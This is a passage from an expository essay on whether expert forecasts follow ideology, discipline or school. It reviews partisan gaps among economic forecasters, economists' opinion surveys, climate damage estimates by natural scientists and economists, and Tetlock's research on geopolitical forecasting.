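To explain this pattern, Kay and colleagues use a model in which forecasters combine noisy data with priors that their politics have influenced. The model applies Bayes' rule to a quantity instead of a yes-or-no claim. In the textbook version, a forecaster starts with a prior guess about growth and some uncertainty about that guess, which the model measures as a variance. Data then supply a signal, which is the true figure plus random noise with a variance of its own. The best forecast is a weighted average of the two:

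forecast = w × prior guess + (1 − w) × signal

w = noise variance / (noise variance + prior variance)

The noisier the data, the more weight the prior gets. If two forecasters see the same signal and are equally unsure of their priors, the signal cancels out of the difference between their forecasts, which equals w, the weight on the prior, times the difference between their priors.

Suppose a Republican's prior guess is one point above a Democrat's, and both priors have a variance of 3 (all these numbers are invented). If the noise in the growth data has a variance of 2, then w, the weight on the prior, is 2/5 and the forecasts end up 0.4 points apart. If the noise in the unemployment data has a variance of only 0.1, w is about 0.03, and a one-point gap in priors shrinks to 0.03 points. A survey would detect the gap in the growth forecasts but miss the one in the unemployment forecasts,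 although the two forecasters disagreed just as much about both beforehand. On this account, forecasts of something as unprecedented as an AI catastrophe should depend even more on priors.

Forecasters disagree more about GDP than about the other variables, as the model requires. The July slides describe an exception for inflation, which had stayed near 2% for most of the period. When it rose under Joe Biden, Republican forecasters predicted higher inflation than Democrats did. This fits the model, which implies that a gap should open when inflation becomes harder to predict, but it is only one episode.

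Households show a similar pattern in *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (2026), which uses surveys spanning 12 US presidential elections since 1980. People's expectations for the national economy reversed sharply along party lines when the presidency switched parties, but their expectations for their own finances and jobs did not. People know far more about their own finances than about the national economy, so their politics influences their personal expectations less.

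According to the slides, the gaps may instead be missing because forecasters think politics affects GDP more than it affects the other variables. Republicans and Democrats might then have the same priors about unemployment, so noisy data would not produce a gap between their forecasts. The results for unemployment and interest rates fit either explanation. The Biden episode slightly favors the noisy-data model, because it suggests that the parties did have different priors about inflation, which became visible once they could affect forecasts.

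Noise doesn't explain why the gap opens only under Republican presidents. Kay and colleagues attribute this to tax cuts, because they think Republican economists sincerely expect more growth from them than other economists do. Using Google search data to measure when tax cuts were in the news, they found that Republican forecasters became more optimistic at those times. A forecaster could hold this belief through a long career, since major tax cuts come only once or twice a decade and growth depends on so much else that one disappointing year is weak evidence against it.

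Forecasters might instead bias their forecasts on purpose. *Biased Forecasts and Voting*, a study of the Brexit referendum, models a forecaster who favors one side and must choose between lying to sway the vote and keeping a reputation for honesty. The American results don't fit this explanation well. Republican economists who wanted to hurt Democratic presidents would have predicted low growth under them, but they didn't. Voters also care about prices and jobs, but party had no detectable effect on those forecasts over the whole period.

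### What changed between the versions

The February 2023 draft covered 35 Democrats and 27 Republicans from 2003 to 2020, a period with only three presidents. Its abstract reported that Democrats' growth forecasts were 0.4 points higher, relative to Republicans', when a Democrat was president. The 2025 abstract instead describes the result in terms of Republicans. It also adds the noisy-data model, the evidence on tax cuts, and the claim that Republicans' optimism made them less accurate.

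The size of the gap hardly changed between versions, and in every version it appeared only under Republican presidents. But the group that seemed responsible for it did change. In the February draft, both groups seemed to favor their own side. The Democrats' average forecast was 0.15 points higher under a Democratic president, and the Republicans' was 0.26 points higher under a Republican one. With data going back to 1986, the Democrats' shift disappeared and the Republicans' grew to 0.47 points.

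The gap between Republican and Democratic forecasts is the more reliable finding, because both groups were forecasting the same economy in the same month. Deciding whether Republicans were too optimistic or Democrats too pessimistic means comparing one group's forecasts across presidencies, when the economy also differed. The accuracy results suggest that Republicans were too optimistic, though the doubt about recessions still applies.

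### Theory and technique

Economists can be sorted into schools by theory or technique as well as by party. Keynesians think governments can steady an economy by adjusting spending and taxes, while monetarists put more weight on the money supply. Some forecasters rely on large statistical models and others mostly on judgment. In *Forecaster ideology, forecasting technique, and the accuracy of economic forecasts*, Batchelor and Dua (1990) examined how a forecaster's theory and technique relate to accuracy.

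Victor Zarnowitz argued in *Has macro forecasting failed* that no single method is generally best. Forecasters using many different methods continued to forecast the same variables, and their errors stayed widely scattered, so the leading forecasters could not be ranked clearly by accuracy. He thought this was why most of them combined methods. Mixing methods also makes technique a poor marker of school, because a forecaster who averages a statistical model with a hunch fits both schools.

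The survival of many methods is only indirect evidence that they work equally well, because clients may pay for something other than accuracy. The February 2023 draft cites Laster and colleagues, who found that forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity stray furthest from the consensus. Such a forecaster could keep a poor method for years because it produces striking numbers.

### Economists' opinions

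Surveys of economists' opinions show more ideology than most of the scored forecasts do, but those opinions reflect values as well as predictions. Whether an economist supports raising the minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs they expect it to eliminate and partly on how much they value higher pay for the workers who keep their jobs. Two economists can agree about the job losses and still disagree about the policy, and no later outcome will show that either was wrong about the policy.

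Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, tried to separate disagreement over estimates from disagreement over values. In 1996 they surveyed specialists at 40 leading American research universities and received replies from 65 labor economists and 69 public economists. The economists rated policies from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favor), estimated quantities such as the effect of wages on employment, and answered questions about values, such as how far the government should redistribute income.

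The economists' policy ratings had a typical standard deviation of about 29 points, roughly what they would have if spread evenly across the whole scale. Of 13 proposals, only a higher gasoline tax had a strong consensus for or against it. The median answers to factual questions agreed well with published research. The median labor economist thought that raising the minimum wage by 10% would reduce teenage employment by 1%, although the middle half of the answers ran from no effect to a 3% fall. Policy views were usually more closely related to values than to these estimates, so much of the policy disagreement would probably have remained even if the economists had agreed on the estimates.

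Many of the economists were also too sure of their estimates. Fuchs and colleagues asked each respondent for a range that they were 95% confident contained the true value. For most of the quantities, a large proportion of those ranges didn't include the group's average estimate.

In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) found much more agreement. They studied 41 prominent economists from seven top departments, whom the University of Chicago's business school had asked whether they agreed with 80 statements about current economic questions. Only 6% of the answers contradicted the consensus. On questions with a large academic literature, economists were 8 percentage points less likely to contradict the consensus than on questions with none, and 25 points less likely to say they were uncertain. Gordon and Dahl suggest that differing priors still matter when there is little research,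 which is close to the noisy-data model.

They also looked for opposing camps among the panel's economists and found none. Economists with doctorates from the same university were no more likely to agree with each other than with anyone else, unlike the Oxford and Harvard philosophers G. A. Cohen described. On questions where a free-market economist might differ from one worried about inequality or market failure, the panel's answers looked as if its members all shared the same tendencies.

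Other researchers have since found ideology in the same panel's answers. A 2016 re-analysis by van Gunten and colleagues, as described in Javdani and Chang's *Who said or what said?* (2023), found a consistent ideological dimension related to party, department and social networks. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, found that more conservative panelists gave more free-market answers. This held both for politics predicted from the panelists' writing and for the known politics of twenty panelists.

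The results can all be right, because they come from tests for different patterns. Gordon and Dahl tested whether the panel split into separate groups, or whether its members departed from a common pattern in any way. Opinions can range from left to right without forming separate groups. With only 41 people, a broad test can easily miss a modest political tilt that a test using outside information about politics would detect.

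Gordon and Dahl's definition of consensus also made agreement easier to find. When the panel considered whether the Federal Reserve's new policies would add at least 1% to growth in 2012, 41% were uncertain and 54% disagreed. Gordon and Dahl counted this as consensus because nobody agreed with the statement. Jelveh and colleagues found that the panel's members leaned more Democratic than the average economist, which leaves fewer conservatives to form a separate group. *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* raises a similar objection and cites a wider survey in which Democratic and Republican voters often gave quite different answers. In that survey, 49.3% of economics professors opposed raising the minimum wage.

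### Politics in research findings

Jelveh and colleagues also looked for political leanings in research papers, where peer review and statistical methods should make them hardest to find. They identified 2,471 published economists who had shown their politics by donating to campaigns or signing petitions, and trained a program to predict an economist's politics from the phrases in their papers. Given one left-leaning and one right-leaning economist at random, the best version identified which was which 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

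Economists' predicted politics also correlated with their published results. One example is their estimates of the elasticity of top earners' incomes, which measures how strongly those incomes respond to taxes. When the elasticity is low, taxes change people's behavior little, so a government can set a higher rate. A standard formula sets the best top tax rate at 1/(1 + 1.5 × elasticity). Moving from the most left-leaning to the most right-leaning researchers on the topic would raise the estimated elasticity by 0.24 and lower the recommended rate from 77% to 60%.

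This correlation between politics and published estimates doesn't show that politics produced the results, because economists who keep finding that taxes do a lot of damage may become more conservative as a result. But it does make it harder to separate school from evidence. If researchers' politics affects which methods they choose or which results they report, school has already influenced the evidence that forecasters read, and many studies in a large literature could share the same bias.

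Javdani and Chang used an experiment, which avoids the question of which came first. They showed 2,425 economists in 19 countries 15 statements by prominent, mostly mainstream economists. Each participant saw each statement randomly attributed to a mainstream source, a less mainstream one, or no one. Replacing the mainstream name with a less mainstream one reduced agreement by 7.3%, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Removing the name reduced it by 11.3%, or about a third of a standard deviation. Yet 82% of participants said people should judge a statement only by its content.

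Javdani and Chang interpret this as both ideological bias and deference to authority. The evidence for deference is stronger, because economists agreed with a statement more when it had a less mainstream name attached than when it had no name. If hostility to rival schools were the main force, adding such a name would probably have lowered agreement.

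## Do climate forecasts follow discipline or school?

Climate researchers from different disciplines mostly agree about how much the planet will warm this century, but they have disagreed widely about how much economic damage the warming will do. Warming follows physical laws that scientists can test against measurements. Damage also depends on how future societies live, how well they adapt and how much they value what they lose.

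### How much will the planet warm?

Climate sensitivity, a key physical quantity, is the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In *Subjective judgements by climate experts*, Morgan and Keith (1995) studied scientists' views of the climate through expert elicitation. Morgan defines this method in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* as asking specialists for carefully reasoned judgments about an uncertain quantity, often as a probability distribution. For *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010) interviewed 14 leading climate scientists face to face about three scenarios. People interviewed separately can give extreme views that they might hold back in a group, according to a draft report from the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP, 2008).

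Most of the 14 expected another 20 years of research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly, and so far they look partly right. *A network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* explains that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, narrowed its range for climate sensitivity in its latest report by combining several lines of evidence. But the latest climate models differ from each other more than the previous generation did.

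Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed only climate scientists, so their study can't show whether disciplines differ. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed a broader group, 211 IPCC report authors. The IPCC's three working groups cover physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways to limit it. The median respondent expected warming to peak at 2.7°C by 2100, and 86% expected more than 2°C.

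Wynes and colleagues predicted that authors who study solutions would be more optimistic than those who study effects. They found a difference on only one of four questions, the chance of reaching 3°C by 2100. The median answer was 40% among authors who study solutions, 50% among physical scientists and 60% among authors who study effects. The groups did not differ significantly on peak warming, the year when net carbon dioxide emissions will reach zero, or how much carbon dioxide people will remove from the air in 2050.

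The published test statistics give a rough estimate of the between-school share of the variance in authors' answers, with the answers converted to ranks. Working group accounts for about 5% of the variance on the 3°C question and less than 1.5% on each of the others. Assigning authors to three groups at random would produce a share of about 1% on average.

This agreement may come partly from shared reading. The median answer of 2.7°C matches a published projection of warming under current national policies, and some authors may have repeated it. The authors' answers are also inconsistent, because their median year for net-zero emissions was 2075, which in IPCC scenarios goes with only about 2°C of warming. All of them also belong to one intellectual community, the IPCC, so they could share a bias.

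Wynes and colleagues also asked the authors how they thought their peers would answer. The authors' own answers correlated strongly with the answers they expected from peers, at 0.55 to 0.78 across the four questions, compared with an average of 0.31 in 115 earlier studies of this tendency on many subjects. An author who expected extreme warming usually thought that colleagues did too. Yet the median guess about peers' warming forecasts was correct, because overestimates and underestimates balanced out. On the other two questions, authors thought their peers were slightly more optimistic than they were.

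Wynes and colleagues think people were projecting their own views onto others. If so, even specialists who write reports together don't know each other's estimates as accurately as Aumann's theorem requires.

### Nineteen experts on economic damage

The best-known evidence of a split between disciplines comes from Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, which reports interviews with 19 experts about the economic effects of warming. Nordhaus, an economist, found an enormous range of estimates and an enormous difference between mainstream economists and natural scientists. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, published the estimates of the 18 experts who completed this part of the survey. These are the averages of their best estimates of the loss in world output:

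| Group | People | 3°C warmer by 2090 | 6°C warmer by 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 2 | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 3 | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Others, mostly mainstream economists | 13 | 1.4% | 5.5% |

At 3°C, the natural scientists' average was about nine times that of the mostly mainstream economists, and at 6°C it was seven times as high. (Roughgarden and Schneider print 3.9% for the last figure in the table, which would make the ratio ten, but that average seems to leave out one person's answer of 20%.)

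The group sizes in the table are inferred, because the individual answers are labelled only by number. Nordhaus interviewed three climate scientists, but the published averages match the individual answers only if two of them gave estimates. For 3°C, one said 5% and the other 21%. One environmental economist said 16.3%, more than three times the lower of those two estimates. With these groupings, discipline accounts for about 49% of the variance at 3°C, compared with an average of 12% if the same 18 people were sorted at random. So the split was probably real, but a ratio that depends on two people deserves little weight.

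Nordhaus's critics often cite a larger ratio. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) quotes his remark that economists who worked mainly outside environmental economics gave estimates about one-thirtieth as large as the natural scientists'. The remark must refer to something other than the best estimates for 3°C, because even the eight lowest of those average 0.9%, about one-fifteenth of the natural scientists' 13%.

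How Nordhaus combined the answers mattered for policy. He dropped the three highest and three lowest estimates, a common way to keep a few odd answers from distorting an average. This removed both natural scientists' estimates, so the result left out their discipline's view. In Nordhaus's original model of the climate and the economy, the recommended initial carbon tax was about $5 a ton. When Roughgarden and Schneider put the natural scientists' best estimates into the model, the recommended taxes were about six times as high.

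### Larger surveys

For *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, Pindyck (2018) wrote to 6,833 people who had published highly cited climate research and received usable answers from about 9% of them. Among these respondents, 183 said their expertise was mainly in economics, 329 said climate science and 80 said both. They estimated the probability that climate change would reduce world output by various amounts in 50 years if governments took no further action, and how far emissions growth would have to fall to prevent a loss of 20% or more.

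Pindyck used these answers to calculate the social cost of carbon implied by each person's views, which is the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide in today's money. The average was $174 for economists and $316 for climate scientists, a ratio of 1.8. Economists put the most likely loss of output in 2066 at 8.6% on average and climate scientists put it at 12.1%, a ratio of 1.4. The two disciplines nearly agreed on the loss in 2150, with averages of 29.0% and 31.5%.

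Which discipline's answers give the higher cost of carbon depends on the method. Pindyck also pooled each discipline's answers and fitted a single probability curve to each pool. Climate scientists' answers gave a higher cost than economists' with one type of curve ($200 against $149) and about the same cost with another. With a third type, which puts more probability on extreme losses, economists' answers gave the higher cost ($348 against $270).

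Individual cost estimates within each discipline also ranged from near zero to more than $1,000, a much wider spread than the gap between the two averages. If the standard deviation was about as large as the mean, which is plausible for estimates with such a long upper tail, discipline accounts for only about 6% of the variance. The low response rate adds doubt, because people with strong views may have been more likely to respond. Pindyck acknowledges that some respondents may even have deliberately exaggerated their estimates.

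Other large surveys covered only people who study the economics of climate change, so they give no ratio between disciplines. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021), at New York University, invited 2,169 economists to a survey by Peter Howard and Derek Sylvan, and 738 took part. The participants expected large economic losses, as in the institute's earlier surveys. Skeptical Science's *95% consensus of expert economists* reports that 78% of the 365 participants in the 2015 survey thought climate change was likely or extremely likely to harm long-run growth. They expected a loss of roughly 10% of output in the warming scenario they were asked about, according to Sustainable Brands' *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed*. That is much closer to the natural scientists' estimate in 1994 than to the mainstream economists' estimate.

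For *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) sent a survey to the 176 researchers who had published estimates of the social cost of carbon. Of the 68 who replied, 48 completed it. On average, these 48 put the true cost at $142 and thought published estimates averaged $60. The published average was actually $132, though the median was $39. They seem to have overlooked the very high estimates in their own literature, so some of the gap they saw between their own estimates and the published ones didn't exist.

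### What separates the disciplines

Some of the disagreement is about substitutability, or how well other goods can make up for what warming destroys. If more manufactured goods can make up for a lost coral reef, a richer future society will hardly miss it. Otherwise, nature becomes more valuable as it grows scarcer, and the losses grow. Roughgarden and Schneider found that the experts with the highest damage estimates in 1994 also tended to put more of the damage outside the standard national accounts. The specialists surveyed by Moore and colleagues attributed $13 of the $82 gap between their own estimates and the published ones to limited substitutability, more than to any other change in how models work.

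Experts also disagree about the chance of extreme outcomes. Pindyck gives the example of an expert who thinks a 2% loss of output is most likely and assigns only a 9% chance to losses of 20% or 50%. Those unlikely losses still make up about 59% of the expert's average expected loss. Two people can therefore agree on the most likely outcome and still disagree greatly about the cost of carbon. This helps explain why respondents to Pindyck's survey who were more confident in their probabilities had much lower carbon costs. Their most likely losses were about the same as everyone else's, but they usually gave extreme losses a lower probability.

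Damage estimates also depend on whether warming reduces output once or slows its growth. If growth falls from 2% a year to 1.5%, the economy will be about 31% smaller after 75 years than it would have been. Losses build up like this only if the damage persists. Moore and colleagues found that including persistent damage raises the estimated cost of carbon by roughly half.

The discount rate has an equally large effect on the cost of carbon. It is the yearly rate at which losses count for less the further in the future they occur. At 3.4%, the average in the published studies, $1,000 of damage in a hundred years counts as about $35 today. At 2.3%, the average that economic experts recommended in an earlier survey, it counts as about $103. The choice of rate depends partly on how much the present generation owes to later ones, which measurement cannot settle.

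But discounting doesn't explain the gap between disciplines in Pindyck's survey. The $174 and $316 averages use the same 3% rate for everyone. Pindyck also used respondents' own rates, which averaged 3.1% for climate scientists and 2.7% for economists, the opposite of what one would expect if economists cared less about the future. Moore and colleagues also report that philosophers recommend rates similar to the economists'.

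The disciplines also draw on different kinds of research, and they can read the same study differently. Natural scientists tend to start with physical changes, including tipping points, where a little extra warming sets off a much larger change. Economists more often start with estimates of how temperature affects output. Nordhaus's critics complain that he justified leaving tipping points out of his damage estimates by citing a review that warned several could arrive this century. One participant in Nordhaus's survey marveled that economists would put a number on the damage from only a global average temperature.

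### Has evidence narrowed the gap?

Natural scientists' estimates of lost output were about nine times economists' in Nordhaus's survey, but only 1.4 times in Pindyck's. Much of that fall is probably because most of Nordhaus's economists worked mainly on subjects other than the environment, while all of Pindyck's had written highly cited climate research. It is fairer to compare Pindyck's economists with Nordhaus's three environmental economists, whose average estimate was 6.6%, about half the natural scientists' 13.0%. On that basis, the ratio fell only from 2 to 1.4. This smaller fall could easily be chance, since the earlier ratio is based on five people and the surveys' questions differed in date and wording.

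There is better evidence that economists who study climate change have raised their estimates. According to Moore and colleagues, published estimates of the cost of carbon averaged $25 in studies before 2008, $124 in studies from 2008 to 2015, and $168 in later ones. The NYU Law article *Institute for Policy Integrity survey shows top economists agree on climate change* reports a median of $50 for the economists in the institute's 2009 survey, though medians on this question are usually well below averages.

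New evidence probably explains part of the rise. Later studies use better climate models and newer data on how heat affects economies, and both tend to increase the estimated cost. But researchers also changed their assumptions about values, such as how much to discount the future and whether a dollar lost by a poor person should count for more than one lost by a rich person. Counting losses to the poor more heavily more than doubles the estimated cost on average. Researchers surveyed by Moore and colleagues disagreed about this change more than any other change to the models, and 19% said it didn't improve the estimates.

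Economists' views could have moved toward those of natural scientists because economists learned something, or because people who were already worried about the climate went into climate economics. Telling these apart would require surveying the same economists repeatedly, which none of these studies did. Finding out which discipline makes the larger errors is even harder. As Roughgarden and Schneider point out, the direct test is to let the climate change substantially and compare the actual damage with each group's estimates.

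## Do geopolitical forecasts follow ideology or theory?

Most political forecasts can be checked within a few years, unlike forecasts of climate damage in 2100. Experts on world politics also have strong ideological and theoretical commitments, so their records can show whether those commitments affect what they predict and how often they are right.

### Twenty years of expert forecasts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist now at the University of Pennsylvania, got the idea for the best-known study of these records while listening to eminent experts discuss Soviet intentions during the Cold War. They contradicted one another, and counterarguments didn't change their minds. Between 1984 and 2003, he collected numerical forecasts from 284 professors, officials, journalists and other experts, then published the results in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

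PanAm Post's *Why Experts Almost Always Get It Wrong* (2019) puts the study's size at roughly 28,000 predictions, while A Medley of Potpourri's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) puts it at 82,361 probability estimates. The two figures are consistent if most predictions gave a probability for each of three possible outcomes. Collins describes questions of this kind in *Expert Political judgment*. For example, an expert might divide ten points among three ranges for economic growth: below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%.

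Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how well someone's probabilities match what happens: of all the outcomes to which a well-calibrated expert gives 70%, about 70% occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Someone who says 30% every day, in a city where it rains on 30% of days, has perfect calibration and no discrimination. The Brier score combines the two:

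Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − discrimination

Uncertainty here depends only on how often the events occur. For the rain it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the person who always says 30% scores 0.21. Someone who could separate wet days from dry ones perfectly would score 0.

The experts did only slightly better than guessing. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that they were less accurate than simple rules that assumed the recent past would continue, and much less accurate than statistical models. Knowing a subject well raised their confidence more than their accuracy. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock names overconfidence as the major finding.

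### What experts believed and how they thought

Tetlock compared forecasters on the left with those on the right, optimists with pessimists, and realists with institutionalists. Realists think states compete for power because nobody can enforce rules on them, while institutionalists think international organizations and agreements can restrain them. Forecasters' beliefs did little to predict their accuracy. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), conservatives did no better or worse than liberals, and the same was true of optimists and pessimists.

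But ideology did affect what people forecast. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls how American experts saw the Soviet Union before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Liberals worried that Ronald Reagan was driving the Soviets back toward Stalinism. Conservatives thought the Soviet system could be contained but would never change. Nobody expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's.

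Both camps were wrong about the Soviet Union in ways that matched their politics. Over thousands of questions about many countries, such errors can balance out, because a bias that makes an expert less accurate on one question may make them more accurate on another. Liberals and conservatives would then have similar average scores even if politics influenced many of their forecasts. The errors can't balance out this way when the forecast is about a single event, such as an AI catastrophe.

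Style of thinking predicted accuracy much better. Tetlock used a questionnaire about how experts reasoned to place them on a scale between "hedgehogs" and "foxes", labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it to every subject. Foxes know many small things, combine ideas that may conflict, and change their minds more readily when something unexpected happens. The two groups also explained their views differently. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" than "however", while foxes often used words such as "although" and "but".

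Foxes beat hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination. *Expert Political Judgment* notes that hedgehogs predicted too much change. This mistake is natural for someone with one powerful theory, because following any theory to its conclusion tends to produce a dramatic prediction, and in most years governments and borders stay as they were. A Marxist and a libertarian can both make this mistake, which helps explain why accuracy depended less on which theory people held than on how hard they pushed it.

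### Defending a failed forecast

After the Soviet Union collapsed, nearly everyone felt vindicated. Conservatives who had said the system couldn't change now said American pressure had forced it to. Tetlock found that experts had a stock of such defenses. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes two of the most common. Experts using the close-call defense say the predicted event almost happened, and those using the timing defense say it will still happen eventually.

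Either defense may be true, since some events do come close to happening and others come late. But experts can use these defenses after almost any failed forecast, especially a vague one. Depending on context, "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%.

Tetlock tested whether experts were making excuses by asking them in advance how much various outcomes should change their minds. In an invented example, an expert is 70% sure that her view of a country is right and 30% sure that a rival view is. She gives a coup a 20% chance if she is right and a 60% chance if the rival view is. Because a coup is three times as likely under the rival view, if one happens, the odds that she is right should fall to a third of what they were, from 2.33 (0.7/0.3) to 0.78, a probability of 44%. If she lowers her probability only to 65%, she has made about a fifth of the change that her own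 answers require.

Experts whose predictions failed seldom changed their minds as much as they had said they should. Hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, fell further short than foxes, who draw on many ideas. Different priors can't justify this, because each expert's change of mind was measured against what that expert had said it should be.

### Criticisms of the study

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) say in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the study's specialists beat chance but struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and had trouble beating base rates on subjects such as leadership changes. They reject many reviewers' summary that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, so the study's most famous result is partly a misreading.

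In *Expert Political Judgment*, Bayesian Investor accepts that hedgehogs are wrong more often but asks whether the pattern continues at the fox end of the scale. If it doesn't, the lesson is to avoid extreme hedgehogs, not to become as fox-like as possible. The finding is also a correlation. People chose their own styles of thinking, so something else about foxes may have made them more accurate.

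A more basic objection is that experts learn to explain politics, not to predict it, so a poor forecasting record is weak evidence against their expertise. *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024) accepts that a realist's forecasting record is weak evidence about whether realism is true, since forecasting also takes detailed knowledge of the case. But it argues that the record helps show how far to trust that person's claims about what a policy will do. That seems a fair reply, at least for experts who publicly recommend policies.

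### Can training and teamwork help?

The experts in Tetlock's first study also worked under poor conditions, with little training or feedback. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, tested how much better people could do. It was one of several groups in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, which scored every group on the same measure. Mellers et al. (2014) describe how the project tested training, teamwork and tracking (grouping the best performers together) by randomly assigning forecasters to different conditions. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of the fox and hedgehog comparison.

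In research that Tetlock and colleagues cite, training improved accuracy by about 8–12%, and selecting superforecasters improved it by 25–40%. If the top scorers had only been lucky, their results should have fallen back toward the average the next year. Mellers et al. later reported that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. But the project had put them in elite teams, so their later success reflects their surroundings as well as their talent.

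The case that these methods also weaken ideological divisions is more indirect. A paper featured in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018) sets out the theory that tournaments reward people for changing their minds when the facts change, so opposing camps should converge. When everyone's forecasts become more accurate, they usually also move closer together. But this could reduce ordinary errors as much as ideological ones, in which case ideology would account for the same share of a smaller disagreement.

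The evidence is better that ideology has little effect on who forecasts well. *Predicting progress* describes a three-year tournament in which 520 people forecast global trends such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide levels. Their political ideology did little to explain their accuracy, much as in Tetlock's first study.

### Do international relations scholars forecast by school?

Scholars of international relations openly identify with theoretical schools. The main schools besides realism are liberalism, which emphasizes trade, democracy and international institutions, and constructivism, which emphasizes ideas and norms. Liberalism here means a theory of world politics, not a position on the American left. The Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) project at the College of William & Mary regularly surveys these scholars.

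*TRIP Snap Poll I* (Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) asked scholars at US institutions whether Russian forces would intervene in Ukraine. The poll ran from February 24 to 27, 2014, and Russian forces controlled Sevastopol airport on February 28. According to The New Republic's *2014's Worst Predictions*, fewer than 14% of the 908 scholars who responded said Russia would use force, and 57% said it wouldn't.

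Good Authority's *Who predicted Russia's military intervention* compares scholars' answers by school. Scholars who belonged to no school were slightly more likely than realists to be right, and both groups did better than liberals and constructivists. Liberals often gave a firm "no", while constructivists often said they didn't know. Liberals were still less likely to be right after a regression adjusted for other characteristics, and so were scholars at the 25 top-ranked institutions.

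These differences are much smaller than the disagreement within schools. The published figures imply that about 10% of the 237 liberals and constructivists predicted the intervention, compared with about 15% of everyone else. That gap explains only about 0.5% of the variance in who predicted it. Knowledge of the subject seemed to matter about as much as school. Among liberals and constructivists, 15% of those who studied international law and organizations predicted the intervention, compared with 7% of those who didn't.

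It was also only one event. As Good Authority points out, a school of conspiracy theorists who expect war in every crisis would have predicted this one correctly. Realists may have done better because they understood Russia, or because they generally expect more conflict. Telling these explanations apart would take polls on a series of crises, including some in which nobody attacked.

In a TRIP poll that opened in December 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 56% of scholars expected Russia to use force against Ukrainian troops or in new parts of Ukraine within a year, 20% didn't, and 24% didn't know, according to Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*. This poll isn't strictly comparable with the 2014 one, because its question covered a whole year and would have counted a fairly small operation, but the proportion expecting force was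 42 points higher than in 2014, when the gap between schools was only about 5 points. By then, scholars of every school could see that Russia had seized Crimea and was massing troops near the border.

School is more clearly connected with policy advice. Farley's *On Paradigms Mattering* reports a TRIP survey on whether the United States should use force if Iran acquired a nuclear weapon. Thirty percent of realists said yes, compared with 19% of liberals, 18% of constructivists and 16% of others. Large majorities in every school still opposed using force. Two scholars had recently argued that realism encourages restraint toward Iran, so even people who know the theory well disagree about which policy it implies. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, scholars of all schools mostly opposed it.

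*Challenges to Creative Thinking* found a similar connection among US military officers. The theory officers expressed when discussing a crisis correlated with whether they recommended standing firm or launching a limited strike. But the officers gave these theories to justify their recommendations, so some may have chosen the action first and the theory afterward. Advice also depends on values, as it did for the economists who disagreed about the minimum wage.

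### Forecasts 25 years ahead

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock also asked small groups of experts to forecast up to 25 years ahead, and he and his colleagues scored the answers in 2022. They chose subjects that change slowly, because nobody could reasonably predict who would be president in 25 years. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Fifteen of the 47 participants specialized in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group specialized in border disputes or secession.

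The nuclear specialists did clearly better than everyone else, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. Both groups had almost perfect calibration, and the gap came from discrimination, where the specialists scored 0.046 and the others 0.023. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so worry about their own subject didn't make them more prone to false alarms.

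Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes. They scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference well within chance. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that borders change for too many different reasons for general expertise to help much, while building a bomb requires a known set of technical and political conditions. Tetlock and colleagues discuss his suggestion in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply to commentators.

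Another commentator, Etel Solingen, proposed that theory misled the non-specialists. Many scholars at the time were neorealists, who expect insecure states to arm themselves, so they would have overestimated how many countries would build a bomb. The reply compares average 25-year forecasts to test this idea:

| Country | Nuclear specialists | Others | Became a declared nuclear power? |
|---|---|---|---|
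| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| Twelve places neorealists worry about less | 4% | 8% | No |

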